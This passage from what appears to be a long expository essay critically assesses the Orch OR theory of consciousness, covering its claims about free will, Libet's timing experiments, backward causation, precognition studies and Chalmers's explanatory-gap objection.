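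Hameroff adds that single-celled organisms have no synapses, yet *Paramecium* finds food and mates, and a slime mould can escape a maze, using microtubules to sense and move. He also estimates that a neuron's billion tubulins, each switching ten million times a second, could perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, as many as conventional estimates give for all the brain's synapses. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every tubulin computes all the time. Hameroff concedes that extra computing power would not help with free will, since a faster classical computer inside the neuron would still be algorithmic.

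The variable thresholds have a more ordinary explanation, without quantum computation. Naundorf, Fred Wolf and Maxim Volgushev, who published the recordings in 2006, thought that the sodium channels which start a pulse might help one another to open, which would be a departure from Hodgkin and Huxley. David McCormick, Yousheng Shu and Yuguo Yu replied in 2007 that even this departure was unnecessary. Pulses begin in the axon, but the electrode usually sits in the cell body, some distance away. Continuing input changes the voltage at the cell body while the pulse spreads back, so the threshold looks variable there even if the pulse started at a fairly constant voltage. In 2008 the same three researchers recorded from both places at once and found considerably less variation in the axon.

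Naundorf and colleagues defended their interpretation, and the argument about sodium channels continued. For Orch OR, the location of the unexplained variation matters more than who was right about the channels. Hameroff places it where the axon begins, but McCormick's group found that most of the variation disappears there. The remaining variation could have ordinary causes, such as how fast the voltage rises.

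### Neither chance nor algorithm

Hameroff answers determinism by dividing a choice into two stages. Suppose the woman's microtubules hold "tea" and "coffee" in superposition. Her thirst, her memory of last week's bad coffee and the smell from the next table have entered through her synapses and set the starting state. The state then evolves according to the Schrödinger equation, and parts of it reinforce or cancel one another, which changes the weights of the two orders. Suppose the computation ends with a weight of 0.6 on tea and 0.8 on coffee. Everything up to this point is deterministic, and a computer with enough time and memory could reproduce it.

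The superposition then reaches the gravitational threshold and collapses. By the Born rule, the chance of tea is 0.36 and the chance of coffee is 0.64, but textbook quantum mechanics doesn't explain why this particular collapse gives tea. Penrose thinks the geometry of space and time, at a scale of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, contains what Hameroff calls "non-computable values", which influence which alternative survives. Hameroff concludes that conscious choices are "neither random nor algorithmically deterministic".

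The word "algorithmically" matters in that conclusion because a non-computable law could still be deterministic and fix a single future, as the halting box showed. Hameroff then asks whether the universe unfolds or exists all at once as a "block", and answers that in Orch OR "consciousness unfolds the universe". But non-computability favours neither picture, and he gives no separate argument for an open future.

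Nobody has written down an equation for the influence. E = ħ/t gives roughly when a collapse will happen but not which alternative it will select, and Hameroff and Penrose attribute the selection to "some non-computational new physics". They do not say which feature of the geometry matters or why something at 10⁻³⁵ metres would favour tea when the woman has good reason to want it. Her reasons do shape the weights, but that happens in the algorithmic stage.

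It is also unclear how the influence relates to the Born rule. Hameroff calls it a "bias". A literal bias would mean that, over many similar choices, tea would be chosen noticeably more or less often than 36 times in 100, so physicists could in principle detect it by counting outcomes. Alternatively, the influence might settle each outcome without changing the long-run frequencies. Counting would then not detect it, because the outcomes would follow a non-computable pattern but look random. Even a real bias would be hard to find in the laboratory, because on Hameroff and Penrose's account random surroundings mask it in ordinary collapses.

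Chance also remains in the theory, because the moment of collapse is random. If the weights are still changing, the probability that the woman chooses tea depends partly on when collapse occurs.

### Does consciousness arrive too late?

Brain activity associated with consciously perceiving a stimulus typically appears 150 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus, yet people often respond within about 100. Hameroff takes several examples from the psychologist Max Velmans. In conversation, a listener grasps a word's meaning and starts to respond after about 200 milliseconds, but the electrical sign of consciously recognising the word comes at about 400. By 200 milliseconds, the listener has heard only two of the word's basic sounds, and on average 87 words begin with the same two. Tennis players also seem to return serves before they could consciously have seen the ball leave the racket. The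 philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Daniel Wegner take such findings to show that the sense of conscious control is often a story the brain constructs afterwards.

The best-known evidence comes from voluntary movements. In the 1960s Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke recorded electrical activity over the motor areas of people who moved a finger whenever they liked. A slow build-up, the readiness potential, began about 800 milliseconds before the movement. In 1983 the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues repeated the experiment, asking people to note the position of a spot of light circling a clock face when they first felt the urge to move. On average, people reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential for unplanned movements began about 550 milliseconds before it, so the brain activity seemed to start some 350 milliseconds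 before the conscious urge.

Libet concluded that the brain starts such actions unconsciously, though he thought a person might still veto them. Hameroff accepts the timings but argues that the conscious decision starts the readiness potential, which the movement needs as preparation, by sending quantum information back to the earlier time. On his account, people decide when they feel they decide, and their decision causes the movement.

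### How a decision would reach back

The idea comes from a puzzle about entanglement. Two electrons can be entangled so that measurements of their vertical spin always give opposite results, however far apart the electrons are and whichever is measured first. Penrose suggests that quantum information, which he calls "quanglement", runs from the first measurement back in time to the place where the pair formed, and then forward to the other electron. Other interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions without anything going back in time, so experiments on entangled pairs do not favour Penrose's explanation over theirs.

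Hameroff applies the picture to the brain, proposing that each collapse sends quantum information back to an earlier superposition, along with some of the gravitational self-energy E. This adds to the E already building up there, so the earlier state may reach its threshold sooner and affect which neurons fire.

Hameroff needs information to travel back by hundreds of milliseconds, but most collapses in the theory seem too short for this. He and Penrose expect the effect to extend over roughly the time a collapse takes, and suggest that this might reach 500 milliseconds or more. But a typical conscious moment in the theory lasts 25 milliseconds, while Libet's gap is about 350. In the newer version with beats, a collapse may take only 10⁻⁸ seconds, which is 35 million times too short. A half-second collapse would cover the gap, but would allow only about two conscious moments a second instead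 of 40. Perhaps each collapse in a chain could pass information to the one before it, but Hameroff does not work this out.

A more basic problem is that entanglement cannot by itself carry a message to another place or time. Someone who measures the spin of one electron in an entangled pair gets "up" half the time, whatever anyone does to its partner before or afterwards. The correlation appears only when someone compares the two sets of results.

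Hameroff and Penrose both accept that entanglement alone cannot carry a message. They reply that it can do more in combination with ordinary signals, as in quantum teleportation, where a sender transfers a quantum state by measuring two particles and sending the results to a receiver by an ordinary signal. But until those results arrive, the receiver's particle gives only random readings. The ordinary signal always travels forward in time, so teleportation offers no way for a decision to organise brain activity 350 milliseconds earlier. If a later decision to move makes a potential rise, and a later decision to stay still does not, anyone watching the earlier recording could learn something about the future, which would amount to receiving a message from it.

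Hameroff's second defence is that, according to some interpretations, an influence on the past creates no paradox as long as nobody has consciously observed the events it changes. This is hard to reconcile with Orch OR, in which collapse is an objective event that needs no observer. An amplifier and a recorder move a large amount of matter in response to a brain signal, so by Penrose's own formula the alternatives in the recording should be settled almost at once, well before any later decision could alter them.

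The laboratory experiments that Hameroff cites do not remove the difficulty. In one, by Xiao-song Ma and colleagues, Alice and Bob each measure one particle from a separate entangled pair. A third experimenter, Victor, receives the other two particles and chooses, after Alice and Bob have finished, whether to measure them jointly or separately. If he measures them jointly, Alice's and Bob's earlier results show the correlations typical of entanglement. Hameroff concludes that a conscious choice can affect previous events. But the correlations appear only after someone sorts Alice's and Bob's results into groups using Victor's outcomes. Without that sorting, their records look the same whatever Victor does. Moreover, a quantum random number generator made Victor's choice, so consciousness played no part in it. Anton Zeilinger, the senior physicist on the experiment, said that quantum mechanics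 can "mimic" an influence on the past, which is a weaker claim than Hameroff's.

The rule that entanglement cannot carry messages also causes trouble for Hameroff's answer to determinism. Suppose someone could push the first electron of each entangled pair towards "up" 80 times in 100. Its partner would then read "down" 80 times in 100 instead of 50, and a person measuring the partners could detect the push. If a chooser's wishes could bias outcomes in this way, entanglement could be used to send messages, and Hameroff would lose the protection from paradox that he relies on. A bias that nobody can steer avoids this problem, but then it is hard to see how the selection is the chooser's own.

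### Another reading of the readiness potential

Hameroff's proposal also assumes that Libet read the readiness potential correctly, as the start of a specific preparation to move. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different account. They modelled the relevant brain activity as a quantity x that changes in each small step of time Δt by

(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a weak, constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x back down, so x tends to settle near I/k. The last term is noise, with c setting its size and ξ a fresh random number at each step. The person moves when x crosses a threshold slightly above I/k.

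Because x changes gradually, the noise produces slow waves, and a movement usually happens when one of them carries x over the threshold. Researchers obtain a readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. In the model, this lines up the crests of many waves, so the average rises gradually from long before the movement, even though no single trial contains a decision to move at that early point.

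The model predicts what should happen if people have to move as soon as they hear a sudden click. Some clicks will arrive when x is already high, and responses to these should be the fastest. Schurger and colleagues tested this and found a slow build-up of activity before the click on the trials with the fastest responses. Because nobody could predict the clicks, this activity could not have been preparation for them.

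On this account, the commitment to move comes when x crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and close to the time when people say they decided. That leaves no 350-millisecond gap for backward referral to close. This does not establish that conscious decisions control movements, because the crossing might cause both the movement and the feeling of deciding. But it removes the main experimental reason for thinking that conscious decisions come too late to do so.

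Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the potential the model explains. Eoin Travers, Maja Friedemann and Patrick Haggard argued in 2021 that the potential reflects a planned expectation of acting, not just noise. But even if some of the early activity is real preparation, it need not be a final decision. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues trained a computer to detect the potential in real time and switch on a red light telling people not to move. People could often still cancel the movement up to about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun. These cancelled movements are hard to explain by backward referral, at least where the light came before the person had decided anything, because the potential occurred without the later decision that should have produced it.

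The readiness potential may also have little to do with choices that people care about. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. The potential was largely absent when the choice determined how much money a charity would receive, but it appeared when the choice made no difference to the donation. Libet's finger movements are like the second kind of choice, because there was no reason to move at one moment rather than another.

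Some supporters of a quantum brain abandon the idea that conscious decisions control what we do. Yurchenko (2021), in *Why the Quantum Brain?*, takes Libet-type experiments to show that conscious intentions have no power over the underlying neural activity. Yurchenko suggests that random quantum events, perhaps in the brainstem, spread through networks of neurons and prevent the past from determining what the brain does, though the conscious person would still have no say in it. This proposal needs neither microtubule computation nor information from the future, but it relies on the older interpretation of Libet's results as much as Hameroff does.

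### Libet's patients and the coloured spots

Hameroff relies more on another set of Libet's experiments, with patients who were awake during brain surgery. A touch on the hand produced a sharp electrical response in the cortex after about 30 milliseconds, followed by several hundred milliseconds of further activity. Patients seemed to feel the touch almost at once. When Libet stimulated the hand area of the cortex directly, the early response was absent, and the stimulation had to continue for up to 500 milliseconds before patients felt anything in the hand. When stimulating a pathway to the cortex produced the early response with only brief activity after it, patients felt nothing.

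A sensation seemed to need hundreds of milliseconds of brain activity and yet to occur near the start of that activity. Libet proposed that the brain refers the experience back in time to the early response. Hameroff takes this referral to be a physical influence from the later activity, and says that critics ridiculed Libet's claim but never refuted it.

In 2002 Susan Pockett suggested that the 500 milliseconds could be a feature of artificial stimulation, because weak pulses applied directly to the cortex may need to build on one another before they cause any sensation. She argued that Libet's data fit a delay of only about 80 milliseconds for a normal touch, in which case the sensation would not need to be referred back in time.

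Even if the longer delay is right, no influence has to travel backwards in time. A brain can represent an event as having happened before the representation was complete, much as someone can finish a diary entry on Wednesday and date it Monday. Patients in the main sensory study reported which of two sensations seemed to come first. Such reports can show the order in which events seemed to happen, but not when the experience itself took place. Hameroff describes the patients as timing their sensations with Libet's fast clock, but Libet used that clock in the finger experiments.

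The colour phi effect raises a similar issue. A red spot flashes on the left of a screen, followed a fraction of a second later by a green spot on the right. Viewers report one spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. Dennett says that the brain cannot know at the halfway point that green is coming, so it fills in the change afterwards, either by revising the memory or by delaying the experience slightly. If the spot on the right is unexpectedly red, viewers see one spot that stays red all the way. Hameroff instead proposes that viewers see the colour change in real time, using information from their brain's near future.

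One could test this by letting a computer choose the second colour at random and asking viewers to name it before it appears. If they did better than chance, they would be receiving information from the future, which the rule that Hameroff accepts forbids. If they did no better than chance, the information was not available in time to guide a response, and backward referral would not have made the experience more useful for control. The effect may show that the feeling of watching a continuous movement is a construction, but it gives no reason to think that the construction uses information from the future.

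### Precognition

Hameroff also appeals to parapsychology. In studies of "presentiment", people watch a random sequence of calm and disturbing pictures while electrodes record how easily their skin conducts electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. Some researchers have reported greater arousal half a second to two seconds before the disturbing pictures. One ordinary explanation is that people grow more tense with each calm picture because they feel a disturbing one is due, so their tension would tend to be highest just before a disturbing picture even though the sequence is random.

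In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments testing such claims in a leading psychology journal, with more than 1,000 participants in total. In the first, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the position only after they had guessed. For erotic pictures they were right 53 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. Hameroff acknowledged in 2012 that some attempts to replicate the findings had succeeded and others had failed.

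Larger studies have since failed to reproduce Bem's results. Jeff Galak and colleagues ran seven replications of his memory experiments in 2012, with more than 3,000 participants, and found no effect. Bem and colleagues answered in 2015 by combining 90 experiments, and found a small positive effect. But pooling cannot correct for failed studies that nobody published, or for researchers who tried several analyses and reported the best one. To rule out both problems, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues used procedures that believers and sceptics in the field had agreed in advance. They repeated the curtain experiment with 2,115 participants and reported in 2023 that 49.89 per cent of the guesses were right.

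Even a genuine effect would not have helped Hameroff much. If people really were right 53 per cent of the time, and an experimenter planned to put tomorrow's picture on the same side in 1,000 trials, the majority of 1,000 guesses made today would reveal that side about 97 times in 100. Entanglement cannot send such a message from the future, so Bem's result would be evidence against the quantum rule that Hameroff's account has to respect.

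### What Penrose has signed

Hameroff wrote the 2012 paper alone, and its strongest claims are his own. He asserts that Orch OR can "rescue" free will, appeals to presentiment and Bem's experiments, and interprets colour phi as perception that draws on the future. Penrose has endorsed some of the argument, however. His 2014 review with Hameroff has a section on free will that cites Libet's patients as apparent evidence that experience is referred backwards, mentions other "temporal anomalies in perception and willed choice", and connects Naundorf's variable thresholds with backward effects.

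The joint review is more cautious. It grants that people might be helpless spectators, as the lateness argument implies, and presents quantum effects as apparent loopholes. It cites Penrose's "tentative suggestion" from 1989 that conscious experience might not follow the normal order of time, as long as this causes no contradiction in the outside world. It concludes that Orch OR could allow conscious action to provide "a semblance of free will", and that orchestrated collapses could control behaviour with a non-computable "willed" influence (the quotation marks around "willed" are the review's own).

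Penrose has continued to work on the backward effects as a question in physics. In *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, Penrose (2026) argues that to make sense of gravitational collapse we must distinguish "quantum reality" from familiar classical reality, and that quantum reality has an odd relation to the normal flow of time. His argument draws on entangled pairs, so it does not depend on what the readiness potential means. Penrose has also used his own table tennis as an example of conscious choice. He thinks he consciously decides where to send the ball in much less than half a second, and he is less concerned with whether such a decision is also free.

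## The explanatory-gap objection to Orch OR

Someone can accept all of Hameroff and Penrose's physics and biology, including a non-computable influence that selects tea for the woman in the café, and still object that the theory doesn't explain why that collapse should feel like anything to her. An experiment that only confirmed the theory's scientific claims would not answer this objection.

Supporters of Orch OR claim that it deals with experience itself. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) lists the hard problem, free will and anaesthesia among the things the theory makes explainable. In *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?* (1996), a printed debate with the philosopher Patricia Churchland, Hameroff and Penrose wrote that the collapses "are conscious events" and that their model "attempts to deal directly with the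 nature of experience".

### The argument in five steps

Chalmers did not number the steps of his 1995 argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A physical account of a process describes its structure and dynamics: how its parts are arranged, which states they can be in, and how those states change and affect one another.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics.
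3. Experience needs a further explanation. Once we have explained everything a brain does, we can still sensibly ask why doing it comes with experience.
4. We can coherently conceive of any physical process happening without experience.
5. So the occurrence of a physical process does not by itself entail that there is experience, and naming the process does not explain the experience.

Chalmers thinks that a good explanation of an ordinary phenomenon entails that phenomenon. For example, a full description of water molecules entails that ice floats, because anyone who knew how the molecules pack together could work out that the solid is less dense than the liquid. He thinks that a description of a brain never entails experience in this way.

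The explanatory-gap argument can sound like vitalism, the old belief that no physical mechanism could account for life. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether mechanisms could perform functions such as growth and reproduction, and their doubts faded once biologists showed how mechanisms could. In 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad held both views but distinguished them. He thought that living things needed a non-mechanical explanation, but that being alive, unlike being conscious, just meant behaving in certain ways.

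*Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2002) extends the argument to theories that physicists have not yet devised. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new rules for how they change, and Chalmers expects future theories to do the same. Everything Orch OR adds to ordinary neuroscience seems to be of this kind. The gravitational threshold and entanglement concern how matter is arranged and how its state changes. Even the unknown law that selects tea over coffee would, as far as anyone has described it, be a rule about which state follows which.

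### Non-algorithmic processing and quantum chance

Chalmers calls whatever a theory adds to ordinary neuroscience its "extra ingredient", and asks why that ingredient should account for experience. He raises the question separately for Penrose's and Hameroff's proposals, as they had not yet published their joint paper.

Penrose introduced non-algorithmic processing to explain mathematical insight. Chalmers points out that even if Penrose's disputed arguments about mathematics succeed, they explain how people reason in certain ways, which leaves open why that reasoning comes with experience. Algorithmic processing leaves the same question open, and Chalmers sees no special role for non-algorithmic processing in answering it.

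Hameroff proposed quantum mechanics as the ingredient. Chalmers grants that quantum indeterminism might help to explain random choice, and that nonlocality, the correlations between distant entangled particles, might help to explain how a brain integrates information. But random choice and integration are both functions, so explaining them would solve two of Chalmers's easy problems.

Chalmers suspects that quantum theories of consciousness appeal to people because of a "Law of Minimization of Mystery". Consciousness is mysterious and so is quantum mechanics, so "maybe the two mysteries have a common source". This would explain the theories' appeal, but it doesn't show that they are false. It is also a little unfair to Penrose, whose argument from non-computability gave him a specific reason to connect consciousness with quantum mechanics.

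### Two brains that order the same drinks

The feeling of choosing freely is a good test. Imagine two women, Anna and Beth, with the same reasons, memories and preferences. Their brains differ only in how they settle a choice that remains open after they have weighed their reasons. In Anna's brain, a chip settles it with pseudo-random numbers that a program computes from a starting number. In Beth's brain, a collapse in the microtubules settles it under Penrose's non-computable law. Throughout their lives they make the same choices and say the same things about them.

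This is possible because a program can reproduce any finite list of choices. To guarantee a match, however, the seed would have to be about as long as the list. A seed of 64 binary digits can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different sequences, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes of 10,000 two-way choices.

A complete account of Anna's order includes her inputs, her reasons, the seed, the program and the neurons that fire. Beth's replaces the seed and the program with a superposition, a gravitational threshold and a new law. The threshold explains roughly when Beth's indecision ends, and the law explains why she did not order coffee. The firing of her neurons explains why she says "tea" and why she says that she felt herself decide. But Anna also says that she felt herself decide, and nothing in Beth's account explains why settling on tea feels like anything.

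Hameroff and Penrose could add that each collapse is a moment of experience. That would complete the account, but it does not follow from the rest. One could just as easily add to Anna's account that each number from the chip is a moment of experience.

Penrose and Hameroff do have a reason to prefer their own addition, because a single collapse across thousands of neurons would match the unity of experience. Chalmers accepts that such explanations can work for the structure of experience. For example, the visual system analyses light along three axes, which helps explain why the colours we see vary in three ways (hue, saturation and intensity). But this explanation assumes that seeing colours feels like something.

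*Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from 2026, asks which collapses in Orch OR would go with the redness of red, and why 40 collapses a second would produce a smooth stream of experience and not a flicker. It grants that research on discrete "windows" of perception may help answer the second question, but it finds no clear rule in Orch OR for getting from a quantum state to the character of an experience. Without such a rule, a researcher with a perfect record of the collapses in Beth's brain could tell whether she was tasting tea or coffee only by learning from her reports which collapses go with which taste.

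The example does not settle whether Anna is conscious. If there are no orchestrated collapses anywhere in her brain, Orch OR implies that she feels nothing, although she insists otherwise. Chalmers argues that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, which might seem to imply that she does feel something. In support, he imagines a switch that connects a person's brain either to one of its own circuits or to a silicon copy that does the same job. If the copy changed the experience, flipping the switch could make red things look blue and then red again. The person would never notice, because their thoughts and reports would stay the same, and Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept.

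But the principle may not apply to Anna, because having the same organisation means more than making the same choices. Her chip would also have to match Beth's microtubules in all the situations that never came up, and Penrose would say that no program could do this in general.

*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) offers a different reason to doubt that Anna could lack experience. It argues that beings who talk about feelings they do not have would need to be fine-tuned, which would be an unlikely coincidence, so experience probably affects what people say. It suggests that experience might do this by guiding quantum outcomes, which would make the Born rule incomplete. The coincidence is less striking in Anna's case, because the same neurons produce the reports in both brains. And if the suggestion is right, it gives experience a physical effect without explaining why experience exists.

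### What the objection leaves standing

The explanatory-gap objection does not count against gravitational collapse, quantum states in microtubules or the claim that collapses accompany experience. Chalmers considers looking for the physical basis of experience a reasonable but incomplete strategy, because a full theory also has to explain why and how experience arises from that basis. If orchestrated collapses occurred in every waking brain and stopped whenever an anaesthetic took effect, that would be good evidence that they are closely connected with consciousness, and the objection would not weaken it.

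In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) defends Orch OR partly on evidence of this kind. Wiest also argues that a quantum state could bind many contents into one experience and give consciousness real effects. These would be considerable advantages, but they concern the unity and causal role of experience. To explain why there is experience at all, Wiest relies on a form of panprotopsychism, the view that basic physical things already have properties that can make up experience.

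The objection applies equally to neural and computational theories. Chalmers uses it against the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed that the contents of consciousness are the contents of a "global workspace", which makes information available to many specialised processes in the brain. This might explain how people report what they see and use it in planning, but we could still ask why information in the workspace comes with experience. So the objection alone gives no reason to prefer the global workspace, or Crick and Koch's oscillations, to Orch OR.

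Churchland had a different complaint in the 1996 debate, that quantum coherence in microtubules explained about as much as "pixie dust in the synapses". Her examples of what it left unexplained included remembering past events, filling in the blind spot, hallucinations and the effects of attention, most of which Chalmers would count as easy problems. Hameroff and Penrose could in principle answer her by working out in detail how microtubules store a memory or direct attention. Churchland put her hopes in cognitive neuroscience, though she conceded that it did not yet have a framework for explaining how experience is based in the brain.

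The objection also doesn't rule out every link between consciousness and quantum mechanics. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen develop a version of Wigner's idea that consciousness causes collapse. In the simplest version, the brain states that go with consciousness can never be in superposition. But those states would then in effect be measured continuously, and a quantum state under continuous measurement cannot change, so nobody could ever wake up. Chalmers and McQueen therefore let such superpositions form and then collapse at random. They combine this with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system integrates information. A simple version of the combined theory predicts collapse in certain tiny quantum circuits, but experiments had already shown that those circuits work without it.

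Chalmers and McQueen start with consciousness and give it a physical role, so they do not claim to derive it from collapse. In 1995 Chalmers had already noted that theories of this kind assume consciousness and do nothing to explain how it arises.

Georgiev (2025), who also favors a quantum theory of consciousness, makes a related criticism in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness*. He argues that the hard problem arises whenever a theory starts with particles that feel nothing and has a brain produce experience from them. He tries to avoid it by identifying experiences with the brain's quantum states, which no one can observe directly. On this view, the brain a surgeon sees is only how those experiences look from outside. But the mathematics of a quantum state does not entail that the state is an experience, so Georgiev also has to assume the identity.

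### From what we can conceive to what is possible

The most disputed step in the argument is the claim about what we can conceive. In his 2002 paper, Chalmers illustrates it with a zombie, a being physically identical to a conscious person but without experience. He argues that because zombies are conceivable, they could have existed, perhaps in a universe with different laws, and that experience must therefore be non-physical. He does not think zombies exist, and he thinks the laws of our world probably rule them out.

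The objection to Orch OR requires much less than this, only that a description of a collapse leaves open whether experience goes with it. Physicalists who accept that there is a gap in our understanding can therefore use it too. Others, such as Dennett, deny that anything remains to be explained once we have explained the functions.

One criticism is that zombies may seem conceivable only because we do not know enough. Someone who has never heard of Lagrange's theorem can imagine a computer finding a whole number that is not the sum of four squares, but no such number could exist. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick argues that zombies will stop being conceivable once we have a good explanation of consciousness, so appealing to them now begs the question. Churchland likewise calls the sense of mystery "a psychological fact about us" and denies that it reveals anything about the nature of the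 world.

Chalmers accepts that a truth can follow from others without our seeing how, but he argues that any deduction needs concepts that connect its premises to its conclusion. Physics can entail that something is alive because our concept of life concerns what organisms do, such as growing and reproducing. He thinks our concept of experience has no such connection to structure and dynamics, so learning more physics of the familiar kind would not help us deduce facts about experience.

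This exchange matters for Penrose because he expects a physics unlike any we have. Chalmers cannot show that every possible theory would be limited to structure and dynamics, and he says only that it is unclear what else one could contain. He takes seriously the possibility that a complete theory would describe what mass and charge are in themselves, as well as what they do, and that experience is made of these inner natures. Hameroff and Penrose suggested something similar in 1996, when they asked whether the raw components of experience might be built into the universe. Chalmers revised his view of their theory in response in 1997.

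Another criticism accepts that zombies are conceivable but denies that they are possible. Before chemists analysed water, people could coherently suppose that it was not H₂O. But if water is H₂O, then, as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued, it could not have been anything else. Experience may likewise be identical to a physical process, and we may be able to conceive of one without the other only because we have two concepts of the same thing. This would suit the version of Orch OR on which consciousness is the collapse itself, because there would then be no further question of why consciousness accompanies collapse.

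Kripke himself did not think this worked for experience, and Chalmers develops the reason. People who imagine that water is not H₂O are imagining a world that really is possible, where some other clear, drinkable liquid fills the oceans. Their only mistake is to call that liquid water. We cannot redescribe a zombie in this way, because anything that felt like pain would be pain. Chalmers's *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* defends this inference from a gap in our knowledge to a gap in nature at greater length.

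He also argues that a full physical description of the world would let us deduce that water is H₂O, but not that a certain brain process is an experience. The physicalist Papineau notes that Chalmers traces the explanatory gap to this failure of deduction. Physicalists have answered in three main ways. Papineau holds that identities need no explanation. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that we could deduce even that water is H₂O from physics alone. Christopher Hill and Brian Loar think our concepts of experience work in a special way, so that there would seem to be a gap even if experience were entirely physical.

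Chalmers replies to Hill that we can explain almost any intuition psychologically, including the intuition that there could be red squares, without making it less reliable. He says we need a reason to distrust our intuitions about consciousness in particular. He also thinks a physicalist who accepts an identity nobody can deduce has in effect adopted a new basic law under another name, a move "more akin to theft than to honest toil".

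This dispute remains open, but it affects Orch OR less than it affects dualism. If the physicalists are right, Chalmers has not shown that experience is non-physical, and a collapse might be an experience. Hameroff and Penrose would still need a reason to identify experience with collapse rather than with, for example, synchronised neural firing. If Papineau is right that identities need no explanation, the objection loses much of its force once someone has established an identity. But the physics of collapse alone could not establish one without evidence that experience and collapse always occur together, and that no rival process matches experience equally well.

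### Objective physics and first-person facts

Allori and Bricmont (2025) restate the objection in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*. They argue that quantum mechanics "lies entirely on the 'objective' side of the divide" between our sensations and our account of the world, and conclude that Penrose's arguments would not solve the problem of consciousness even if they were correct.

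Allori and Bricmont favour Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. The theory is deterministic and makes the same predictions as textbook quantum mechanics, but the wave never collapses. If it is true, there are no collapses for Orch OR to identify with experiences. Penrose's gravitational collapse would change the predictions for large enough superpositions, so experiments could in principle decide between the two theories. But Allori and Bricmont's point about objectivity does not depend on de Broglie and Bohm's theory. They admit that it does not solve the mind–body problem either, and add that no physical theory could if the hard problem is as serious as its supporters believe.

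DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, go further than Chalmers, who wants to add experience to the list of the world's basic properties. They doubt that any such list could be complete. Chalmers's proposal commits him to what they call objectivism, the view that reality is a single world whose facts fit together coherently and hold absolutely, not just relative to something.

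Suppose the woman in the café thinks, "I am tasting tea." An objective description would include the fact that this woman is tasting tea at noon, which is as true for the waiter as for her, but not the first-person fact she expresses with "I". If such first-person facts exist, the waiter, who is tasting nothing, has one too: "I am not tasting tea." If both hold absolutely, they contradict each other, so they cannot belong to one coherent world. DeBrota and List conclude that we cannot combine objectivism with first-person facts and the existence of more than one conscious subject.

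DeBrota and List describe three ways of giving up objectivism. First-person facts might hold only relative to a subject, though they doubt that such facts would still be truly first-personal. Reality might be a single world made of fragments that do not fit together. Or there might be many subjective worlds, one for each conscious subject, a view List has defended elsewhere. Most analytic philosophers would avoid all three by denying that there are first-person facts. On their view, the woman's "I am tasting tea" states the same fact as the waiter's "she is tasting tea". The argument is therefore only as strong as the case for first-person facts, whose existence is more controversial than that of experience.

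DeBrota and List find a similar conflict between objectivism and the results of quantum measurements, assuming that distant measurements cannot influence each other and that experimenters can choose their settings independently. They stress that the two problems are parallel and that neither is the key to solving the other. The parallel gives Orch OR little help, because Penrose designed objective reduction to produce a single outcome that holds for everyone, with no observer needed. If first-person facts exist, a complete list of the collapses in the woman's brain would leave them out, even if it also stated which experience went with each collapse.

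## Treating experience as a basic feature of nature

One reply to the explanatory-gap objection is to concede it. If no description of a collapse entails that it feels like anything, perhaps nobody should try to derive experience from collapse. Physicists take electric charge as basic, rather than deriving it from mass or motion, and look for the laws that connect it with everything else. Someone could likewise take experience as basic and look for psychophysical laws, which state which physical events go with which experiences.

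Such laws could involve collapse in two ways. Hameroff and Penrose hold that collapses everywhere in nature carry experience, or some forerunner of it, and that brains organise these events into minds. The physicist Henry Stapp and others hold that consciousness causes or guides collapses.

### Whitehead's events

*Conscious events as orchestrated space-time selections* (Hameroff and Penrose, 1996) describes each orchestrated collapse as a "self-selection" of space-time geometry, in which several geometries coexist until only one remains. Hameroff and Penrose write that if experience is "intimately connected with the very physics underlying space-time structure", then collapse in microtubules offers a new perspective on the hard problem. The gravitational threshold for collapse does not establish this connection, so they have to assume it.

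Penrose and Hameroff found support for the assumption that experience is basic to nature in Whitehead, who argued in the 1920s that the world consists of brief events rather than lasting things. In his view, each event is an "occasion of experience" that has some faint degree of feeling and takes account of earlier events before it ends. An electron is a long series of such occasions, nearly all of them extremely dim. Occasions can become intense and fully conscious in highly organised groups, which Whitehead called societies.

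The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that Whitehead's occasions might be collapses of quantum states. Both are short events in which one of several possibilities becomes fact. Hameroff and Penrose took up the suggestion and added a formula for when an occasion occurs, which Whitehead lacked.

Orch OR matches Whitehead's philosophy only partly. For Whitehead, only occasions exist, so even an undisturbed electron must consist of them. In Penrose's physics, a superposition exists and evolves smoothly between collapses, and a lone electron might go thousands of years without collapsing. Hameroff and Penrose borrow the idea that an event can have an experiential side, but in their theory the physical world continues to exist between events.

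### Electrons, rocks and neutron stars

A basic law should hold outside brains as well as inside them. Hameroff and Powell accept this in *The conscious connection*, arguing that the theory is logically consistent only if every collapse at Penrose's threshold is a moment of conscious experience, even in a lifeless object.

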